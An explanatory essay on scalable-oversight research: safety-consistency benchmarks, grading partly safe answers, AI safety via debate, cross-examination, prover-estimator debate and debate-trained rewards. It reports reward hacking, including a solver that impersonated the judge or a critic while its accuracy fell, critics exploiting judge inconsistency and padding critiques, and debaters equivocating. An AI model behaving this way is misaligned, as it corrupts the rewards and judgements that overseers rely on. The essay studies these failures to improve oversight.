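A model can have a good average safety score and still respond inconsistently to similar requests. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use one. A model passes a set only if its answers to all three versions are safe.

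This measure can differ greatly from the average. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are unsafe. The model passes 80% of the sets if its unsafe answers fill whole sets, but only 40% if no set contains more than one. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 passed more sets.

Dual-use requests caused most of the difficulty. Each was worded five ways. Averaged over 20 models, all five wordings got safe answers for 53% of requests and unsafe answers for 21%. For the other 25%, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording. A label for the answer to one wording is therefore weak evidence of whether the answer to another is safe.

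Uppaal and colleagues also sorted answers to dual-use requests by the kind of help they gave:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

High-level answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones, because an explanation without steps can still reveal a weak point or an effective strategy. This is a problem for the middle response mode in safe-completion training, which relies on general guidance. The type of answer was left to the models, so the riskiest requests may have tended to get high-level answers. Even so, labellers should judge an answer by what it makes easier for a reader to do, rather than mark it as safe merely because it is vague.

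When the researchers showed the models the requests again and asked how to respond, GPT-5.4 often recognised that requests it had answered unsafely called for a limited answer or a refusal. Better intent labels would not fix this kind of failure, because the model had judged the request correctly but still gave too much detail.

The true rates of unsafe answers may be higher. In a check of 120 answers, the AI judge rated harm on dual-use prompts 0.71 points less severe than people did, on a scale from 0 to 3. The gap was only 0.08 on benign and malicious prompts, so the judge was least reliable on the partly safe answers that most need a grade.

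### Where a hard line makes sense

A hard line is the better choice when a single detail could do serious harm. Nineteen harmless sentences do not offset a dangerous twentieth, because a reader can use that one alone. If a severe injury counts 1,000 times as much as the benefit of a fully helpful answer, the expected harm from even a 1 in 500 chance of causing one is twice that benefit. A reward that lets helpfulness offset part of the safety score would encourage the policy to take such risks. The line should depend on something a judge can check, such as the leaflet's maximum dose.

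Grades are more useful when the harm is mild, reversible or disputed. If a slightly too detailed overview gets the same reward as complete instructions, training does not favour the overview, and the policy may learn to refuse as the easiest way to stay safe.

To keep these options open, labellers can record the four judgements separately. They should label intent before reading the answer, then mark the passage that breaks the policy, rate the harm it would cause if someone acted on it, and rate helpfulness last. For the painkiller answer, they would record a benign request, a wrong maximum dose with severe potential harm, and mostly helpful content. The wrong dose would fail the gate. Under a graded rule, the vague advice to wait "a few hours" would lower the reward slightly, so a version with the right dose and the same vague advice would still receive most of the reward.

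## Using debate to judge claims that are partly right

A labeller can mark a dangerous dose only after noticing it. In a long program or a scientific argument, the fault may be too well hidden for any labeller to find. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second model to point it out. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may know much less than the models do, then picks a winner. The verdict determines both models' rewards, and one model's gain is the other's loss. After training, the developer can use a model's first answer without holding a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

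"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters answering the question of where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide how long a passport takes, which doesn't require knowing everything about both places. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on the beaches or any other merit of the two answers.

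For debates to stay this short, exposing one flaw has to be enough to win, even if the opponent made other good points. That works for the painkiller answer if the rival answer is sound, since the rival only has to mention the maximum dose. But suppose the rival gives the right dose and wrongly says that every cold remedy is safe to take with the painkiller. Each debater can then expose a dangerous flaw. The judge still has to pick one of them, and the suggested instruction to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing" doesn't explain how to compare the dangers. Whichever answer wins, training reinforces its error along with the rest. The verdict, like any record of wins and losses, also doesn't show how good the winning answer was.

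### Asking which answer is better

In 2019 and 2020, Christiano worked with Elizabeth Barnes and others at OpenAI to test debates between people on tricky physics problems. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and the judge didn't know the physics. Free-form debates often failed because the dishonest debater could dodge questions, or break the problem down in a misleading way and then fill in the parts with true statements.

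The researchers responded by asking judges which answer was better instead of which was true. "The King of France is bald" is hard to call true or false because France has no king, but a judge can still prefer an answer that points this out. If a medicine's leaflet says to leave at least four hours between doses, "take another dose after a few hours" is neither plainly true nor plainly false, but "wait at least four hours" is clearly better. Judges can therefore compare imprecise claims in a debate, though their verdict still doesn't show whether either answer is good enough to use.

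They also narrowed the dispute. Each debater supports an answer with smaller claims, the opponent objects to one, and the next round is only about that claim. The judge decides the debate on the last disagreement. Irving and colleagues had shown why this can work with the example of counting the primes below a very large number. If a debater's total is wrong, the count for the lower or the upper half of the range must be wrong too. The opponent says which half, the debater splits that half again, and so on until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. A range of a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds.

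A debate about a total can fairly be decided on a single number, because one miscount makes the total wrong. But a medical answer can still be good despite a mistake about a rare side effect, and some answers mislead even though every smaller claim in them is true. The OpenAI researchers therefore also let a debater dispute, in each round, whether the smaller claims together make the answer better.

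### Cross-examination

Narrowing a dispute lets a dishonest debater change the meaning of a word between rounds. Suppose the debater says there are five primes between 0 and 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater supports this by claiming that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first claim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent challenges the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each list looks right by itself, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

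Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater, saved when it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. Whatever it answers, part of the argument fails:

| What "between" includes | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | What the opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | The sum, which counts 5 twice |
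| Only the upper end | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The claim of two primes between 5 and 10 |
| Only the lower end | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The claim of three primes between 0 and 5 |

If several copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. (People can't make copies of themselves, so the human debaters needed substitutes, such as going back to an earlier round and replaying it.)

The same method would help with "after a few hours" by giving the judge a definite claim to label. If the copy explains that it meant two hours, the claim is wrong. If it meant at least four, the advice is right but badly worded.

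An early experiment in *AI safety via debate* suggests that making debaters commit to a specific answer helps the honest side. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit a picture showed, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels they chose to reveal. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a digit in advance and 74.4% when it did not. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because when the liar didn't name a digit, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

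### Questions with no single answer

Some disputes have no right answer. Whether viruses are alive, for example, depends on the definition of life, so a debate can't settle it with more facts. A judge could declare a tie, or favour the debater who explains why the question is badly posed. For questions that are too hard to answer, *AI safety via debate* similarly recommends that the judge reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if the debater can defend that admission against the opponent. Otherwise, debaters could safely answer every question with "nobody can know". A tie doesn't help, though, when somebody has to choose between two courses of action.

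In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges gave probabilities instead of bare verdicts so they could report low confidence after a confusing or undecidable debate. The debaters also need a reason to state their confidence truthfully. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. If the judge checks the claim and picks whoever was closer, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. To prevent this, OpenAI researchers proposed a scoring rule that penalizes confident errors. With a logarithmic rule, the accurate debater averages −0.10 and the exaggerator −0.18. Both debaters rate the same claim, so neither can avoid the penalty by switching to one that is certain to be false.

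Another objection is that both debaters are likely to say false things early in training. If judges reward only complete honesty, a debater that lies a little may do no better than one that lies a lot, in which case training doesn't make the policy more honest. One reply is that the debater that lies more will usually get caught first. This works only if judges ignore trivial errors, because otherwise a debater can win by pointing out an irrelevant one.

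In *How should AI debate be judged?*, abramdemski (2020) points out that an honest judge may make this worse. Catching one debater in a lie doesn't show that the other's answer is right, so a judge who votes for the more plausible answer may leave the lie unpunished.

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy suggests a graded verdict. The judge states the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the two answers are correct, and the debaters receive $p_1-p_2$ and $p_2-p_1$. If an argument moves the judge from 50% for each answer to 60% and 40%, the debater who made it earns 0.2 instead of a full win. But the rewards depend on how confident the judge is that each answer is correct, not how good the answers are. If the judge knows that both painkiller answers contain an error, both probabilities are 0 and neither debater earns anything, even if one error is trivial and the other could kill.

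### Prover-estimator debate

Narrowing a dispute also fails when the honest debater can't find the false claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater argues that the number is prime by claiming that each of, say, twenty ranges contains no factors. Both debaters know that at least one of these twenty claims is false, but finding it would require factoring the number, which may be far too slow. The honest debater has to guess and will probably challenge a true claim. Similar arguments came up in the OpenAI debates about physics.

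Prover-estimator debate gives the two models different jobs. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low. The next round breaks that subclaim down in turn, and in the last round a human judges it directly. Apart from a factor that grows from round to round, the prover's reward is

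$$a\,(z-p),$$

where $p$ is the estimator's probability and $a$ is −1 for a bet that it is too high, 1 for a bet that it is too low and 0 for no bet. In the last round, $z$ is 1 if the human judges the claim true and 0 otherwise. In earlier rounds, the protocol draws $z$ at random using the estimator's new probabilities, so the prover can profit if the estimator contradicts itself.

Suppose exactly one of the twenty claims about factors is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 95% chance of being true. If the prover bets that 95% is too high, it earns 0.95 when the claim is false and loses 0.05 when the claim is true. Since the claim is false 5% of the time, this bet and its opposite both earn zero on average. The estimator therefore no longer has to find the false claim, as long as it estimates realistically how likely each claim is to be false.

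The danger is that an estimator could reject sound arguments by being slightly doubtful about everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. Suppose each subclaim's recorded answer has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of differing from the truth. An argument is stable with parameter $\rho$ if, for every $\varepsilon$,

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

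Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose eight of twelve studies do. Overturning two of those eight removes the majority. If the two are chosen at random, each of the eight has a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, but the conclusion always changes, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof with twenty essential steps fails if one step is wrong. If that step is chosen at random, each step has a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, but the proof always fails, so $\rho$ is 20. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on overlapping evidence better than those that rest on long chains of reasoning.

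Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover receives an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator, provided it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. Here $d$ measures how many times the debate breaks a claim down. They also prove that for any prover, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions it answers correctly. This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, and the limit holds even if the argument is unstable or nobody can find the flaw. Instability can therefore cause the protocol to reject a true claim, but it doesn't let a prover gain reward by lying.

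These guarantees are about averages, and the rewards can be small. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/256. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The protocol dates from 2025, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the definition of stability.

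The estimator gives the probability that a claim is true, not the degree to which it is true. Every subclaim in the theorem is either true or false, and the final human judgement is yes or no. Before the estimator could rate the advice to wait "a few hours", someone would have to turn it into a claim that is either true or false, such as "a reader who follows this will wait at least four hours".

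### Training a model by debate

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the main test of debate as a source of rewards, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed fixed. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic that read each solution and argued that it was wrong. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes for "correct", and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

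| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the true answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic. With the judge alone, the solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. A developer who has no true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment is valuable.

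A reward of 0.75 in this experiment means that six of the eight votes went to the solver. It reflects the judge's inconsistency, not the share of the solution that is right. The critic learned to exploit this inconsistency by quibbling about the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real. These quibbles rarely won a majority, but one that swings two of the eight votes earns the critic 0.25 without exposing any error. Giving a reward only for winning a majority would remove that incentive but make the reward less smooth.

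The critic could also fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they leave the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. A critic told to confirm correct solutions still became as adversarial as one told to attack them, because only attacks earned a reward.

In another of the group's experiments, a judge with no critic chose the better of two solutions. This led to reward hacking sooner than judging one solution at a time did, because things other than correctness influenced the judge's choice. The group's early debates that allowed a draw did no better than training without a critic. Neither result comes from a task with partly right answers, but both are reasons not to assume that comparing solutions or allowing ties will make a judge more reliable.

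All the problems had right-or-wrong answers, and the judge had instructions to assess only the final answer, so a solution whose errors cancel out should win. The experiment is good evidence that a critic can protect a binary judgement during training, but it didn't test whether a judge can use a debate to distinguish an answer that deserves half marks from one that deserves none.

### When a critic helps the judge

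Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied only the judges' verdicts and did not train any models. They paired five debating models with weaker judges on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The table shows how much higher the judges scored with a critic than when they heard only from the model that wrote the answer. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

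| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. These differences plausibly explain why only three pairs improved, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the pairs that improved were also the most capable ones.

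Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, which is what a developer needs when using the verdict as a reward. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one critique may be enough. That may not hold in training, since Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver reply helped when they made the judge much weaker. Here too, every answer was either right or wrong, and a puzzle solution with one wrong square counted as wrong.

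People may gain more from debates than weak AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants, who chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy stayed about the same when a single AI adviser argued for one statement (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing. Its final accuracy of 57.6% is still a weak basis for a reward.

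Debate affected AI judges' accuracy very differently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the small open model Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. A developer therefore has to test each judge before relying on it.

Carro and colleagues also asked people how confident they were, and more confident judgements were more often right. Across the debate and group experiments, 61.3% of all judgements after a debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Weighting the votes of a small group by confidence gave the best result for people, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. When the researchers made groups of identical AI judges reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

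### Combining evidence that shares a weakness

Votes are most useful when their errors are independent, but the errors of eight votes from one model aren't. If the judge can't detect a kind of mistake, all eight votes will probably miss it, and a unanimous verdict is then little better evidence than a single vote. The same problem affects the evidence in an answer. Five websites that give the same maximum dose are strong support if each took it from the manufacturer, but not if four of them copied the fifth.

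*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that debate and similar methods have no good way to combine linked evidence of this kind. Its main example is a set of ten research papers, each of which suggests that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion, but it could be one in ten if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. The overall conclusion could therefore be far too confident even if every paper is careful and gives an honest estimate of its own uncertainty.

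Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this problem because the estimator gives a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. In the example with twenty ranges, it can give each claim a 95% chance of being true and still give zero probability to all of them being true. If it treated the claims as independent, it would give the false conclusion a 36% chance of being right. But the joint distribution covers only the subclaims within one round, requires much more computation as their number grows, and helps only if the estimator recognises the link between them.

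Bowkis and colleagues add that some subclaims will still require judgement, such as how far a result from one AI system applies to another. Breaking a question down still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is unclear how often that is true for difficult research.

### A debate with itemised verdicts

None of the debate experiments above let the judge give separate verdicts on several faults or grade how serious they were. The design proposed below borrows from rubrics and still needs testing.

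The solver writes an answer, and the critic lists up to three faults within a word limit. For each fault, the critic either quotes a passage and explains what is wrong with it, or names something important that the answer leaves out. If a passage is ambiguous, the critic can first ask a saved copy of the solver to clarify it. The judge votes several times on whether each fault is real. Each fault that wins a majority is then given a severity $s$ on a written scale, from 0.1 for imprecise wording to 1 for a danger to the user. The solver's reward is 1 minus the total severity, with a minimum of 0, so a single dangerous fault reduces the reward to 0.

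For the painkiller answer, this would separate versions that a debate decided by a single flaw treats alike:

| Version | Faults the judge confirms | One flaw loses | Itemised verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Wrong maximum dose, vague gap | 0 | 0 |
| Dose corrected | Vague gap | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both corrected | None | 1 | 1 |

The dataset would store the vote shares separately from the severities. A split vote would then show which faults need review, and the judge's doubt would not count as partial credit.

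To discourage quibbles, the critic could earn $s$ for a fault that the judge confirms and lose a fixed amount $c$ for one that the judge rejects. Raising a fault is then worthwhile when the judge's chance of confirming it is above $c/(s+c)$, a threshold like the one for abstention. With $c = 0.1$, the critic should be at least 50% sure before complaining about vague wording, but only 9% sure before warning of a dangerous dose. The solver shouldn't receive the critic's penalty, or it could learn to bait the critic with correct passages that look wrong. But then the critic's loss is no longer the solver's gain, so the theoretical arguments for debate wouldn't carry over directly.

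The critic might also report one mistake as two faults, so the judge would have to merge duplicates before a program adds up the severities. If the critic learns to exaggerate the severity of faults, as it might, a second judge who sees the confirmed fault but not the critic's argument could set the severity instead.

Proofs that experts have marked from 0 to 7 would make a good first test, because many of them are partly correct. A developer could train three copies of a model with the same weak judge, each on a different reward: a majority verdict, a share of votes or an itemised verdict. At regular intervals, experts would mark a sample of new proofs without knowing which reward had produced them. The itemised verdict would be worth the extra work if it raised the experts' marks more than the other two rewards did. If only the judge's scores rose, the model would have learned to exploit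 the judge or the severity scale.
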